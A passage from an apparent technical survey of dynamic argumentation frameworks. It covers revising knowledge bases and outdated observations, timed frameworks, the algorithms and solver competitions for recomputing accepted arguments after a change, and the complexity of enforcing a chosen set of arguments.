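The drawback is that the agent must build the database, comparing each new potential argument with those it has already stored. A program with n rules has at most 2ⁿ potential arguments, since each is a subset of the rules. Capobianco and colleagues call this a rough upper bound, and their examples fall far below it. The hiring program has nine rules and only 12 potential arguments, against a bound of 512. For 40 rules, however, the bound is about a trillion. Capobianco and colleagues mention significant speed-ups from the database, but neither of these two papers reports running times.

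The initial work of building the database is defended on the grounds that the agent does it only once, because the rules are not expected to change. If they do change, the agent has to revise the database. Deleting a rule removes every pattern that uses it, and a new rule may combine with many of the old ones.

### When the rules change too

In her University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Dynamics in Formal Argumentation*, Carbogim (2000) had already objected to systems that keep the knowledge base fixed. She argued that most of them generate all the arguments before evaluating them, so the only thing that changes is which attacks are known to succeed, whereas people also revise and strengthen their arguments in response to criticism. She distinguished *external* changes, which happen for reasons outside the argument, as ODeLP's observations do, from *guided* changes, which someone makes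 to the knowledge base to support or attack a position. Her thesis concentrates on guided changes.

One of her cases is a debate about aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce on crops. The US Food and Drug Administration had limited them to 20 parts per billion. A supporter of the limit argues that aflatoxins cause cancer in humans because they cause it in animals, and whatever causes a disease in animals also causes it in humans. A critic replies that animal tests are not known to predict human risk reliably.

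Carbogim handles the critic's reply by removing the rule that connects animals with humans, so the supporter's argument disappears. In an argumentation framework, one would normally add the reply as a new argument that attacks the old one. Someone could then defeat the reply, and the supporter's argument would be accepted again. After the removal, someone has to put the rule back or derive the conclusion another way. The removal also eliminates any argument about other chemicals that relied on the same rule.

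Carbogim's notation also records the reason for each change. An agent may withdraw the rule because it has exceptions, for example, or because it is too weak to be general, as when a critic points out that the potency of aflatoxins varies greatly between animal species. The remaining rules are the same in either case, so an agent that only rebuilt its graph would lose the distinction. Carbogim defines a *dynamic argument* as the whole sequence of an initial argument, a revision that makes an attack possible, the attack, a revision that makes an answer possible, and so on. The initial claim is acceptable if the sequence ends with an argument on its side that no further revision can open to attack.

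She also tested what an existing framework could do without such revisions. Her example was a water tank whose pump should stop when a relay opens. If the relay sticks, the pump keeps running and the tank may burst. She modelled the tank in the framework behind assumption-based argumentation. Once the relay had failed, the framework correctly supported the conclusion that the tank was not working properly. An engineer would respond by adding a second relay. Carbogim accepted that one could add it to the rules and evaluate them again, but the framework offered no method for finding that repair. Her criticism is therefore compatible with the rebuilding approach, which correctly evaluates a new design once someone has proposed it.

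### Facts that go out of date

An ODeLP agent can keep an outdated observation even after it rebuilds its arguments. Suppose a delivery robot sees a parcel in the kitchen and later sees it in the hall. Neither observation is the negation of the other, so the robot keeps both. A rule that anything in the hall is not in the kitchen would not help. An ODeLP argument may not contradict an observation, so the robot could not argue that the parcel has left the kitchen. Its designer would have to make the sensors report that the parcel is no longer in the kitchen.

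Capobianco and colleagues also assume that perception is flawless, so when a new observation contradicts an old one, they conclude that the world has changed. This makes the operation an update rather than a revision. A robot with a dirty camera would replace a true fact with a false one and then be unable to argue against the false one.

In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, the philosopher John Pollock (1998) proposed that when something appears to an agent to be the case at time t, the agent has a defeasible reason to believe that it is the case *at t*. "The bridge was open at nine" and "the bridge was closed at ten" do not conflict, so the agent can keep the earlier belief when it adds the later one. Perception can also be wrong. If an object looks red but the agent is wearing rose-coloured glasses, the agent has a reason to distrust the inference from the object's appearance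 to its colour. Pollock gives the agent a weaker reason for belief when perception is less reliable than usual but still better than chance.

To conclude from dated observations that the bridge is open now, the driver must also presume that what was true earlier is still true. *Defeasible Reasoning*, an essay on Pollock's website, calls this presumption *temporal projection*. ODeLP has a similar presumption built in, since it keeps every observation until its negation arrives. If the presumption is instead a separate, defeasible step, other arguments can attack it. For example, a passenger might object that light traffic at six in the morning is a poor guide to traffic at eight. But the agent then has to store dated observations and reason about how long each is likely to hold.

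### Arguments that hold only for a time

Sometimes an agent knows in advance when an argument will apply. Cobo, Martínez and Simari introduced *timed argumentation frameworks* for such cases in 2010. Their later paper *On semantics in dynamic argumentation frameworks* defines such a framework as a triple of arguments, attacks and an availability function, which assigns each argument one or more time intervals. An attack has an effect only while both the attacking and the attacked argument are available.

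*Computational Complexity in Timed Argumentation Frameworks* (Mailly, Maris and Wallner, 2026) gives the example of someone choosing between Toulouse, Vienna and their grandparents' farm for a holiday in 2026. The arguments for the two cities attack each other, and both attack the argument for the farm because the traveller prefers a city. An argument against Toulouse, that flights are expensive, is available from May to August and in December. An argument against Vienna, that hotels are expensive, is available in March, from July to September and in December. The other arguments are always available.

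In May and June, nothing attacks the flights argument, so the traveller accepts it and rejects Toulouse. Only Toulouse was attacking Vienna, so the traveller accepts Vienna and rejects the farm. In July and August the hotels argument becomes available as well. Both cities are now rejected, nothing that is accepted attacks the farm, and the traveller goes to the grandparents. The same calculation for the rest of the year gives these stable extensions:

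| Months | Price arguments available | Stable extensions |
|---|---|---|
| January, February, April, October, November | none | {Toulouse}, {Vienna} |
| March, September | hotels | {hotels, Toulouse} |
| May, June | flights | {flights, Vienna} |
| July, August, December | both | {flights, hotels, farm} |

An agent can also ask whether an argument is acceptable at some point in a period or throughout it. Vienna is sceptically accepted throughout May and June, but no destination is accepted for the whole of May to August, so these arguments don't support staying in one place for all four months.

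The available arguments can change without altering the verdicts. Cobo and colleagues call an interval *static* if the available arguments stay the same, and *steady* if the extensions stay the same. In one of their examples, argument A is available from time 10 to time 30. One argument attacks it until time 20, and a different one attacks it from 21 to 25. Since a fourth argument, D, attacks both attackers, the set {A, D} is admissible from 10 to 30 even though the attackers change. An argument can also have one defender in the first half of an interval and another in the second. An agent may even keep the same conclusion while the arguments for it change, which is enough if it needs only the conclusion to act.

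Researchers have since made other parts of these frameworks depend on time. Budan, Gomez Lucero and colleagues (2015) noted in *Modeling time and valuation in structured argumentation frameworks* that attacks had been permanent in the earlier versions. Mailly and colleagues use a definition that gives attacks their own intervals, which could represent a statute that changes the force of the tenant's argument on a known date. *An approach for Temporal Argumentation Using Labeled Defeasible Logic Programming (l-DeLP)* attaches intervals to facts and rules, so the times at which an argument is available follow from the facts and rules used to build it.

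Mailly and colleagues handle the infinitely many moments in a timed framework by sorting the times at which intervals begin or end. Nothing changes between two neighbouring times, so the agent needs only one ordinary framework for each stretch, and the number of stretches grows in proportion to the size of the timed framework. They proved that deciding whether an argument is credulously accepted at some moment, or at every moment, is NP-complete under complete, preferred and stable semantics. NP-complete problems are among the hardest whose solutions can be checked quickly, and no fast general method for solving them is known. But deciding credulous acceptance is already NP-complete in an ordinary framework, so by this measure time adds no difficulty. Finding every stretch in which an argument is credulously accepted takes at most one ordinary acceptance check per stretch.

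These results assume that the agent knows the intervals in advance. A traveller can find out when hotels are expensive, and a bridge authority can publish its maintenance hours, but a driver cannot know ahead of time when an accident will close the bridge. When one does, the driver has to change the intervals and evaluate the affected periods again.

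## How costly is it to work out the accepted arguments again after each change?

The time needed depends mainly on the semantics. A computer can recompute the grounded extension quickly even in a large framework. Under complete, preferred and stable semantics, deciding whether to accept an argument can take impractically long in the worst case, and an agent that rebuilds its graph after every observation runs that risk each time. Researchers have tried to shorten the computation by reusing work done before the change. This often saves a great deal of time, although one such method was slower than starting from scratch.

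### The cost of a single evaluation

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. The step-by-step procedure for the grounded extension is fast in this sense because it needs at most 1,001 rounds for a framework with 1,000 arguments.

Checking every set of arguments is slow because each extra argument doubles the number of sets. With 60 arguments, a computer that checked a billion sets a second would need more than 36 years. Good solvers skip most of the sets, but credulous acceptance under complete, preferred and stable semantics is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every framework. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed set is admissible and contains the argument, but finding such a set may take a long search. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would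 make all of them fast to solve, including many problems in scheduling and route planning that people have studied for decades.

Mailly lists the costs for the four semantics:

| Semantics | Checking a proposed extension | Credulous acceptance | Sceptical acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | fast | fast | fast |
| Complete | fast | NP-complete | fast |
| Stable | fast | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
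| Preferred | coNP-complete | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

A "no" answer to a coNP-complete problem is easy to check given a counterexample. For sceptical acceptance under stable semantics, the counterexample is a stable extension that does not contain the argument. Checking whether a set is a preferred extension is coNP-complete because it requires ruling out every larger admissible set. Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics is thought to be even harder, since a proposed counterexample must itself pass that check. Under complete semantics, sceptical acceptance can be decided quickly because an argument belongs to every complete extension exactly when it belongs to the grounded one.

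These results do not prove that fast methods are impossible. Whether NP-complete problems have fast general methods remains an open question.

Knowing the answer from before a change does not remove the difficulty. Niskanen and Järvisalo point out in *Algorithms for Dynamic Argumentation Frameworks* that the hardness of evaluating a fixed framework carries over to a changing one. A reasoner could start with arguments that do not attack each other, accept them all, and then add the attacks of a difficult framework one at a time. If every update were fast, this process would solve the difficult framework quickly. Methods that reuse earlier work can therefore save time on many frameworks, but nobody can expect them to be fast on all.

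### Re-evaluating only what a change can reach

Suppose the driver has seven arguments. Four are familiar: a (take the bridge), b (the bridge is reported closed), c (drone pictures show that the report is out of date) and d (the council's drone has a faulty camera). The other three are:

- e: take the tunnel.
- f: bring the camping stove.
- t: the tunnel is shut for cleaning.

As before, c attacks b and b attacks a. Argument a attacks e because the bridge is shorter, and t also attacks e. Argument e attacks f because the tunnel bans gas bottles. At first d attacks nothing, since the driver thinks someone else's drone took the pictures. She accepts {a, c, d, f, t}. Then she learns that the council's drone took the pictures, which adds an attack from d to c.

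Liao, Jin and Koons, in *Dynamics of Argumentation Systems*, outlined a *division-based method* for such cases, which they published in full in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Find the *affected* arguments, which are those that one can reach from the change by following arrows. Here they are c, b, a, e and f.
2. Keep the old verdicts on the *unaffected* arguments, d and t. The driver still accepts both.
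3. Find the *conditioning* arguments, which are the unaffected arguments that attack affected ones. Here they are d and t again.
4. Evaluate the affected arguments while holding the verdicts on the conditioning arguments fixed. Since d defeats c, the driver accepts b and rejects a. Since t defeats e, she accepts f.
5. Combine the two parts. The new extension is {b, d, f, t}.

If the unaffected part has several extensions, the agent repeats the last two steps for each one. The method allows any number of additions and deletions at once. Finding the affected part takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

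The method relies on directionality, which guarantees that arguments outside the reach of a change keep their status. Liao and colleagues presented it for complete, grounded, preferred and *ideal* semantics. Ideal semantics accepts the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension. In *On topology-related properties of abstract argumentation semantics*, Baroni, Giacomin and Liao (2014) later corrected a flawed claim in this work and extended the method, with new results for ideal and stable semantics.

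Liao and colleagues expected their method to be more efficient in most cases but did not test this. The method saves little computation if the change can affect most of the arguments. In the driver's case, it still re-evaluates five of the seven.

### Using the old verdicts to stop sooner

The driver could have stopped at e. She already accepts t, which attacks e, and the change cannot reach t, so she will reject e whatever happens to a. The status of f will stay the same too.

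*Efficient Computation of Extensions for Dynamic Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Alfano, Greco and Parisi, 2017) turns this observation into an algorithm. The algorithm follows the arrows from the change but does not pass through an argument that has an accepted attacker beyond the reach of the change. The arguments it finds form the *influenced set*, here {a, b, c}. It then builds a small framework from these arguments and any accepted outside arguments that attack them, giving d → c → b → a. An ordinary solver finds this framework's extension, {b, d}. The algorithm removes the influenced arguments from the old extension, leaving {d, f, t}, and adds the solver's result to get {b, d, f, t}.

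If an undecided outside argument attacks an influenced one, the algorithm makes the influenced argument attack itself so the solver cannot accept it. In some cases the algorithm can skip the solver. For example, if someone adds an attack from an accepted argument to one that the old extension already defeats, the old extension is still correct.

Alfano and colleagues tested the algorithm by making random changes to frameworks from the 2015 International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA). They compared it with the competition's winning solvers, which started from scratch after each change. For single changes, their algorithm was about 100 times faster on average. The small framework was about 9% of the size of the original, while the part that the division-based method would re-evaluate was 91%. Following arrows alone therefore saved little on these frameworks, and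 most of the benefit came from using the old extension.

The advantage over starting from scratch shrinks when many attacks change together. When about 1% of the attacks changed, the framework to be solved grew to an average of 52% of the original. Starting from scratch became faster once more than 0.1% to 2% of the attacks changed, depending on the semantics and test set. An agent could easily exceed that threshold by replacing one fact on which many arguments depend.

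The algorithm also updates only one extension, which is not enough to determine sceptical acceptance. Alfano and colleagues tried starting from all the old extensions, but this missed about 4% of the new ones on average, and a single missing extension can change whether an argument is sceptically accepted. Under stable semantics, the small framework may have no extension even though the whole framework has one, and the algorithm then has to solve the whole framework.

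*An Efficient Algorithm for Skeptical Preferred Acceptance in Dynamic Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) presents an algorithm that checks whether a single argument the agent cares about is still sceptically accepted after a change. The algorithm keeps the ideal extension up to date, because every argument in that extension is sceptically accepted and no argument the extension attacks is sceptically accepted. It also ignores changes that cannot affect the chosen argument. If the driver asks only whether to bring the stove, the algorithm can repeat the old answer, since the effects of the faulty camera stop at e. In tests it was significantly faster than the solver that had won the 2017 competition on this task. *On the incremental computation of semantics in dynamic argumentation* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to conclusions drawn from changing defeasible rules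 and facts.

### Keeping what a solver has learned

Many leading solvers translate a framework into a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula true. For the original bridge dispute under stable semantics, the formula requires c to be true, b to be true exactly when c is false, and a to be true exactly when b is false. Each solution, or way of making the formula true, corresponds to a stable extension. To test credulous acceptance of a, one adds the condition that a is true and checks whether a solution exists. To test sceptical acceptance, one instead adds the condition that a is false and checks that no solution exists.

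*Incremental* SAT solving keeps the program running from one version of the framework to the next. For every attack that may come or go, Niskanen and Järvisalo add a variable to the formula that switches the attack on or off. If r is the switch for the attack from d to c, the formula states that c is true exactly when r and d are not both true. Learning about the council's drone turns r on. While solving the first version, the program may have derived that a and c are always accepted or rejected together. This holds whether r is on or off, so the program can reuse it.

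The solver μ-toksia also takes two shortcuts. If it found an extension that settled the previous question, it first checks whether that extension also settles the new one. If it found that no suitable extension existed, it records which switch positions the proof depended on, and the answer remains valid as long as the change involves none of them. Checking the old extension first reduced one run from 1,000 seconds to just over 10.

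In 2020 Niskanen and Järvisalo tested μ-toksia on 326 frameworks from the 2019 competition, each with eight changes, and then added random changes to make up to 256. The hardest task was sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics. With 256 changes, μ-toksia took an average of 55 seconds per framework to answer the question for every version, and exceeded the 30-minute limit on two frameworks. CoQuiAAS, another solver, averaged 184 seconds and exceeded the limit on 26. Both averages count a failure as 30 minutes. Niskanen and Järvisalo left the solver pyglaf out of the comparison because it gave wrong answers on 150 of the 326 frameworks in this task with only eight changes.

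These tests gave the solver the whole list of changes in advance, so the formula needed switches only for the attacks that would change. An agent in a changing environment has no such list. It can include a switch for every possible attack and reserve space for future arguments, but this makes the formula much larger.

In *A SAT-based Approach for Argumentation Dynamics*, Lagniez, Lonca and Mailly (2024) reran the 2023 competition with three methods in the same solver, Crustabri. Starting from scratch after each change was faster than using a switch for each attack, however much space they reserved for new arguments. Their own method, which uses one switch for each argument's whole list of attackers, was faster than both. When the list changes, the solver turns off the old version and writes a new one, so it does not have to predict future attacks.

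### The solver competitions

ICCMA introduced a track for changing frameworks in 2019. It had 14 tasks, in which solvers had to find one extension, find all extensions, or decide whether an argument was accepted. ICCMA's *Results* page ranks μ-toksia first overall, CoQuiAAS second and pyglaf third, although CoQuiAAS won eight of the 14 tasks. In 2023 Crustabri won all three tasks in the track.

The latest competition, in 2025, had four tasks, all about deciding whether a single argument is accepted. According to ICCMA's rules, a separate program sends the solver changes and questions while it runs, which is closer to an agent's situation than receiving them all in advance. Each run is limited to 1,200 seconds, and a solver's score is its running time in seconds, or 2,400 if it doesn't finish.

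Only two solvers entered: μ-toksia and Scallop, which comes from the same three researchers as Crustabri. Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, give these average scores:

| Task | Scallop | μ-toksia |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous acceptance, complete semantics | 354.8 | 450.0 |
| Credulous acceptance, stable semantics | 263.2 | 427.6 |
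| Sceptical acceptance, stable semantics | 238.7 | 510.9 |
| Sceptical acceptance, preferred semantics | 229.6 | 581.0 |

Each failure adds 2,400 to a solver's total, so we can infer from the averages that Scallop finished at least 85% of the runs in every task and μ-toksia at least 75%. The two solvers disagreed on one run in the last task, so at least one of them gave a wrong answer. The scores are preliminary, and *ICCMA 2025* (Wallner, 2026) describes the final results as slightly updated.

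### Counting the extensions

An agent may also want to know how many extensions there are, for example to reason about probabilities. Counting extensions requires more than finding one, because a program must account for all of them. *Efficient Incremental #SAT via Cross-Instance Knowledge Reuse* (Bartal, Fried and Lagniez, 2026) presents a program that counts complete extensions as a framework changes.

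The program splits the formula into independent parts, counts the solutions of each and multiplies the results. It stores these counts and reuses them whenever the same part appears in a later version, without needing a list of the changes in advance. For example, two arguments that attack each other have three complete extensions, so two separate disputes of this form have nine in total. If someone then adds an unattacked argument that attacks one side of the first dispute, that dispute has only one complete extension. The program recounts the first dispute and multiplies the result by the stored count of three for the second, which gives a new total of three.

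Bartal and colleagues took 264 frameworks from the 2023 competition and changed each at random to produce a sequence of 1,000 versions. With an hour allowed per sequence, their program completed 203 sequences, compared with 167 for d4, the counter they had built it on, and 148 for ganak, the winner of a 2025 counting competition. They acknowledge that the comparison favours their program because it starts once per sequence, while the others restart for every version. With the sharing of stored counts switched off, their program still completed 187 sequences, so sharing accounts for only 16 of the 36 it completed beyond d4's total. Sharing helped most on the easier sequences. It slightly slowed the program on some of the harder ones, possibly because the stored counts took up so much memory.

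### Random changes and real disputes

Alfano and colleagues and Niskanen and Järvisalo both mention disputes between social network users as an application, but neither group tested its methods on such disputes. Alfano and colleagues and Bartal and colleagues made all their changes at random. Niskanen and Järvisalo used the competition's changes and added random ones. The 2025 competition took its frameworks from generators, some based on random graphs and others on planning or traffic problems, and chose the arguments to ask about at random. None of the sources it lists is a collection of disputes between agents.

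Random changes may make the methods that reuse old verdicts look better than they would in a debate. Many random attacks target arguments that the old extension already defeats, and these often need no new calculation. In a debate, people usually object to something the others accept. If the objection is itself an accepted argument, the old extension now contains a conflict, and the agent has to find a new extension.

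However, real disputes may be easier to evaluate in the first place. The 2025 competition excluded frameworks with fewer than 100 arguments, and many disputes are smaller than that. Its track for assumption-based argumentation included problems from a generator inspired by a real application, and Apostolakis and colleagues describe these problems as computationally simple for the competition's tasks.

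## What must be changed to make a chosen argument accepted?

An agent in a dispute often knows which verdict it wants and has to find a change to the framework that would produce it, a task called *enforcement*. Given a framework, a semantics and a set E of arguments, the agent must make E an extension in *strict* enforcement, or a subset of an extension in *non-strict* enforcement. The rules of the dispute determine which changes the agent may make. For example, they may allow only expansions.

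In Baumann's *What Does it Take to Enforce an Argument?* (2012), the typical case is an agent who wants another agent to accept particular arguments. Suppose the driver's graph is d → c → b → a, so she accepts the faulty camera (d) and the closure of the bridge (b). A passenger wants her to accept a and take the bridge. If he shows her a receipt for the camera's repair, he adds an argument z that attacks d, and she then accepts {z, c, a}. This is non-strict enforcement of {a}, which is enough because the passenger does not mind what else she accepts. Strict enforcement suits an agent who does mind. For example, a supplier may want a customer to accept the reasons for a delay but not the reasons for cancelling the order.

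In enforcement, an agent looks for information that would make others accept arguments they already know. Belief revision also changes what an agent accepts, but it starts with new information that the agent has to accommodate.

### One new argument is enough

Baumann and Brewka (2010), in *Expanding Argumentation Frameworks*, proved that a strong expansion can make any conflict-free set part of an extension. The proof adds a single argument z, which attacks every argument outside the chosen set E and has no attackers:

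1. Nothing attacks z, so z belongs to the grounded extension.
2. Since E is conflict-free, only arguments outside E can attack its members. Argument z attacks all of these, so it defends every member of E.
3. The grounded extension therefore contains E and z. It contains nothing else, because z attacks everything else.
4. E ∪ {z} attacks every argument outside it, so it is also a stable extension.

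E ∪ {z} is the only extension under all four semantics, since every complete extension contains the grounded one and no other argument can be added without a conflict. Even a cautious reasoner would then accept every member of E.

Enforcing {a} in the driver's dispute with this method requires attacking b, c and d. The passenger could attack all three at once by saying that everything the driver has heard about the bridge today is unreliable, or he could attack each with a separate new argument. The theorem guarantees that a suitable graph exists, but the passenger still has to think of arguments that justify its arrows. Prakken (2023) warns that results about bare nodes may rest on assumptions that fail once arguments have internal structure.

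The theorem applies equally to the passenger's opponents. A strong expansion adds no attacks between old arguments, so the driver's earlier set {d, b} is still conflict-free after the passenger speaks. Someone who wants to avoid the bridge can enforce {d, b} again with another new argument, and the passenger can reply in the same way. As long as each side can find another argument, neither has a final advantage.

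### When enforcement is impossible

If one member of E attacks another, no expansion can enforce E, even non-strictly. Expansions never remove attacks, and under all of Dung's semantics, no extension contains two arguments if one attacks the other. The passenger therefore cannot make the driver accept both a and b by adding arguments.

Strict enforcement fails in more cases. Suppose the graph is just b → a and the passenger wants {a} to be an extension. {a} is not admissible, because a does not attack b. A normal expansion cannot add an attack from a to b, since every new attack must involve a new argument. A new argument could attack b, but it would not belong to {a}, so {a} would still not defend itself. For the same reason, no normal expansion can strictly enforce a set that is not already admissible, under any of the four semantics. Under stable semantics, the set must already be a stable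 extension, since a normal expansion cannot add attacks from its members to existing arguments.

Weak expansions are even less useful because they make no new combination of old arguments acceptable under preferred or complete semantics. Baumann proved that the same holds under stable semantics, so a weak expansion can enforce a set only if some extension already contains it.

A local expansion, which adds attacks between old arguments, can succeed where a normal expansion fails. Adding an attack from a to b makes {a} an extension under preferred, complete and stable semantics. In general, a non-empty conflict-free set becomes an extension under these three semantics if its members attack everything outside it. Grounded semantics is an exception because a non-empty grounded extension needs an unattacked argument, and adding attacks cannot remove existing ones. No local expansion of the Nixon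 example therefore gives a non-empty grounded extension.

Baumann and colleagues also consider *local updates*, which may add and remove attacks but leave the set of arguments unchanged. A local update can strictly enforce any non-empty set, even one with internal conflicts. One way is to delete every attack in the graph and then add an attack from each member of the set to every argument outside it.

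Deleting an attack makes sense if somebody had a poor reason for drawing it. In *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Extension Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation* (2017), Wallner, Niskanen and Järvisalo give the example of arguments with unstated premises. People often leave out premises they take to be common knowledge, so whoever draws the graph has to guess them and may draw an attack the speaker never intended. But deleting every attack would discard the whole dispute, so researchers usually look for the smallest change that works.

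### Counting the attacks

Baumann and colleagues illustrate minimal change with a graph that could represent a couple's discussion of their wedding:

- a: hold the wedding in the garden.
- b: it will rain.
- c: there will be a gale.
- d: the forecast is for the wrong day.
- e: the date on the forecast is a misprint.

Arguments b and c attack a. They rely on the same forecast, so d attacks both, and e attacks d. The couple accept {b, c, e} and reject the garden.

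Their planner wants them to accept a. She could answer b with a satellite picture showing no rain clouds and c with a chart showing light winds. This takes two new attacks, and the couple then accept a, e and the two new arguments. Or she could ring the weather office, which confirms that the date on the forecast is correct. This takes one new attack, on e. With e defeated, the couple accept d, reject b and c, and accept a.

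Baumann defines the *characteristic* of a set of arguments as the smallest number of attacks that an agent must add or remove to enforce the set. The characteristic is 0 if an extension already contains the set, and infinite if no permitted change can enforce it. In the wedding dispute, the characteristic of {a} is 1.

An agent cannot find the characteristic by trying every expansion, because there are infinitely many. Baumann therefore gave a formula that uses only the original graph. For a set C under preferred or complete semantics, the agent considers every conflict-free set C′ that contains C and counts the arguments that attack C′ without being attacked by it:

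N(C) = min { |{x : x attacks C′, and C′ does not attack x}| : C ⊆ C′ and C′ is conflict-free }

Three conflict-free sets contain a:

| C′ | Attackers that C′ does not attack | Number |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | b, c | 2 |
| {a, d} | e | 1 |
| {a, e} | b, c | 2 |

The set {a, d} gives the minimum, 1. Defending d saves the planner an attack because d already attacks both objections to the garden. For stable semantics, the agent counts every argument outside C′ that C′ does not attack. This raises the number for {a} to 4 but leaves the minimum at 1.

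The formula gives the same minimum for strong, normal and arbitrary expansions. Each unanswered attacker requires at least one new attack against it, and that attack counts as one change whether it comes from a new argument or an old one. Letting agents add attacks between old arguments therefore does not reduce the number of changes needed for non-strict enforcement under these semantics.

Deleting attacks can reduce the number of changes needed. When deletions are allowed, the agent also considers sets C′ with internal conflicts, and adds the number of attacks inside C′ to the number of changes. In one of Baumann's examples, an agent can enforce a set with one change by disputing an existing attack. It needs two changes if it can only add attacks, and it cannot succeed if its new arguments are too weak to attack old ones.

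Two frameworks can have the same extensions but different characteristics. Suppose b is the argument that the bridge is closed and y is the argument that it is congested. Argument b attacks a, and it also attacks y because a closed bridge has no traffic. The driver accepts only b. If she does not mind congestion, y does not attack a, and one new attack on b makes her accept a. If she does mind, y also attacks a. Defeating b would then make her accept y, so y must be defeated too, and the characteristic is 2. The passenger cannot tell which case he is in just from what she accepts now.

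### What the count leaves out

Baumann counts only attacks because an argument with no attacks to or from it neither creates nor resolves a conflict. But this count treats every attack as equally hard to add or remove. The planner can ring the weather office in a minute, but she may be unable to prove that there will be no gale. Wallner and colleagues suggest giving each possible attack a weight for how reluctant the agent is to add or remove it. The agent then minimises the total weight of its changes, although someone first has to choose the weights.

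The change with the fewest attacks may alter the status of more arguments. If the planner attacks b and c separately, the couple change their minds about a, b and c, but if she attacks only e, they change their minds about all five arguments. An agent who wants to leave most of the others' views unchanged might therefore prefer the two attacks.

The count also leaves out connections between arguments. Baumann and colleagues describe an argument *a* that is part of a larger argument *b*. A new argument that attacks *a* should also attack *b*, but the smallest change to the graph may include only the attack on *a*. Wallner proposes adding such missing information through constraints on changes.

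A characteristic of 0 does not guarantee sceptical acceptance. In the Nixon example, {p} has a characteristic of 0 under preferred semantics, but an agent would still have to add an attack on q to persuade a sceptical listener. Baumann and colleagues describe a related task, *status enforcement*, in which an agent lists the arguments it wants accepted and those it wants rejected, and chooses between credulous and sceptical acceptance.

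### The cost of finding the smallest change

Finding some change that enforces a set is often easy, since the construction with z works for every conflict-free set. Finding the smallest change can be much harder. Wallner and colleagues studied this problem for local updates by asking whether an agent can enforce a given set with at most k added or removed attacks:

| Semantics | Strict enforcement | Non-strict enforcement |
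|---|---|---|
| Stable | fast | NP-complete |
| Complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Grounded | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Preferred | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

Making a set exactly admissible is also fast. The agent removes every attack inside the set, then adds an attack from any member of the set to each outside argument that attacks the set without being attacked by it. Each of these unanswered attackers requires at least one change, and one is enough, so no solution uses fewer changes. For stable semantics, the agent does the same for every outside argument that the set does not yet attack.

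Non-strict enforcement is harder because the agent may choose which other arguments to accept along with the set. Even with k = 0, the agent must determine whether some extension already contains the set. For a single argument, this is the credulous acceptance problem, which is NP-complete under all of these semantics except grounded.

Under complete semantics, strict enforcement is hard because the set must contain every argument it defends. Suppose the planner wants {a} to be a complete extension of the wedding graph. Adding attacks from a to b and c makes {a} admissible but not complete, because nothing attacks e and so every set defends it. Adding an attack from a to e does not help, because a then defends d. Making e attack itself instead makes {a} complete, for a total of three changes. This is the minimum, because b, c and e each require a separate change.

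In a large graph, many such choices can depend on one another. Wallner and colleagues proved this with a small graph in which two arguments, x and y, attack the set that the agent wants to enforce. Each also attacks two other arguments, which must stay out of the extension. Making the set attack both x and y would defend it with few changes, but would also defend those two arguments. The best solution is to choose either x or y for the set to attack and delete the other's attacks on the set, so that the one left unattacked still keeps the two arguments out. When a graph contains many such pairs, the arguments left unattacked may also have to keep further arguments out, and finding a combination of choices that works is as hard as solving a logical formula.

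Enforcement is also hard under grounded semantics, which is more surprising because the grounded extension is fast to compute. Strict enforcement is hard for the same reason as under complete semantics. Non-strict enforcement is hard because a change in one place can bring many distant arguments into the grounded extension, and the agent has to find the right place to make the change.

Strict enforcement under preferred semantics is harder still, since the agent must also ensure that no larger admissible set contains its chosen set. Suppose we add to Nixon's p and q an argument t with no attacks to or from it. The set {t} is already complete, but it is not preferred because {t, p} and {t, q} are admissible. The agent needs two changes to exclude both, such as adding attacks from t on p and q. In general, even checking a proposed solution is coNP-complete, which places the problem in Σ₂ᵖ,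 one level above NP.

Making a chosen argument accepted is still computationally hard when an agent adds arguments instead of changing old attacks. Wallner and colleagues showed that non-strict enforcement from a fixed list of possible new arguments is NP-complete for normal, strong and weak expansions under stable, complete and preferred semantics.

### Solving the problem with MaxSAT

Wallner and colleagues wrote a program called Pakota that translates most of these problems into *maximum satisfiability*, or MaxSAT. A MaxSAT solver looks for a solution that meets all of a problem's hard conditions and as many of its soft conditions as possible.

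For non-strict enforcement, the translation has a variable for each argument, which is true if the argument belongs to the new extension. It also has a variable r(x, y) for every ordered pair of arguments, which is true if x attacks y in the new graph. Under preferred semantics, the hard conditions are:

- Every argument in the chosen set is true.
- If r(x, y) is true, then x and y are not both true.
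- If y is true and r(x, y) is true, then some argument z is true for which r(z, x) is also true.

The last two conditions ensure that the true arguments form an admissible set. This is enough because every admissible set is a subset of some preferred extension. Each soft condition is met when one r(x, y) has the same value as in the original graph, so each one the solver breaks means one added or deleted attack.

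If the graph is b → a and the agent wants a accepted, there are four soft conditions: b attacks a, a does not attack b, a does not attack itself, and b does not attack itself. They cannot all hold, because a would then have an unanswered attacker. The solver can violate just one of them by either deleting the attack on a or adding an attack from a to b. Both solutions are minimal, with a change of size 1.

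Strict enforcement under preferred semantics needs more than one call to a solver. Pakota first finds the smallest change that makes the chosen set a complete extension, then uses a SAT solver to check whether a larger admissible set contains it. If so, Pakota rules out that graph and tries again. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this kind of search with a → b → c, where c also attacks d and e, and a separate argument f attacks nothing. The goal is to make {b, f} a preferred extension. Adding an attack from f to a makes the set admissible, but b now defeats c, so the larger set {b, d, e, f} is admissible too. A solution takes three changes, such as adding attacks from f on a, d and e.

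Wallner and colleagues tested Pakota on random frameworks, using 400 problems for each framework size and a limit of 900 seconds per problem. The sets to enforce contained 5% to 30% of the arguments. With the MaxSAT solver Open-WBO, Pakota solved most problems with 350 arguments in under a second for non-strict enforcement under preferred and stable semantics, and for strict enforcement under complete semantics. The commercial optimiser CPLEX was typically slower but solved more problems within the time limit. For strict enforcement under preferred semantics, Pakota solved most problems with 175 arguments within a second.

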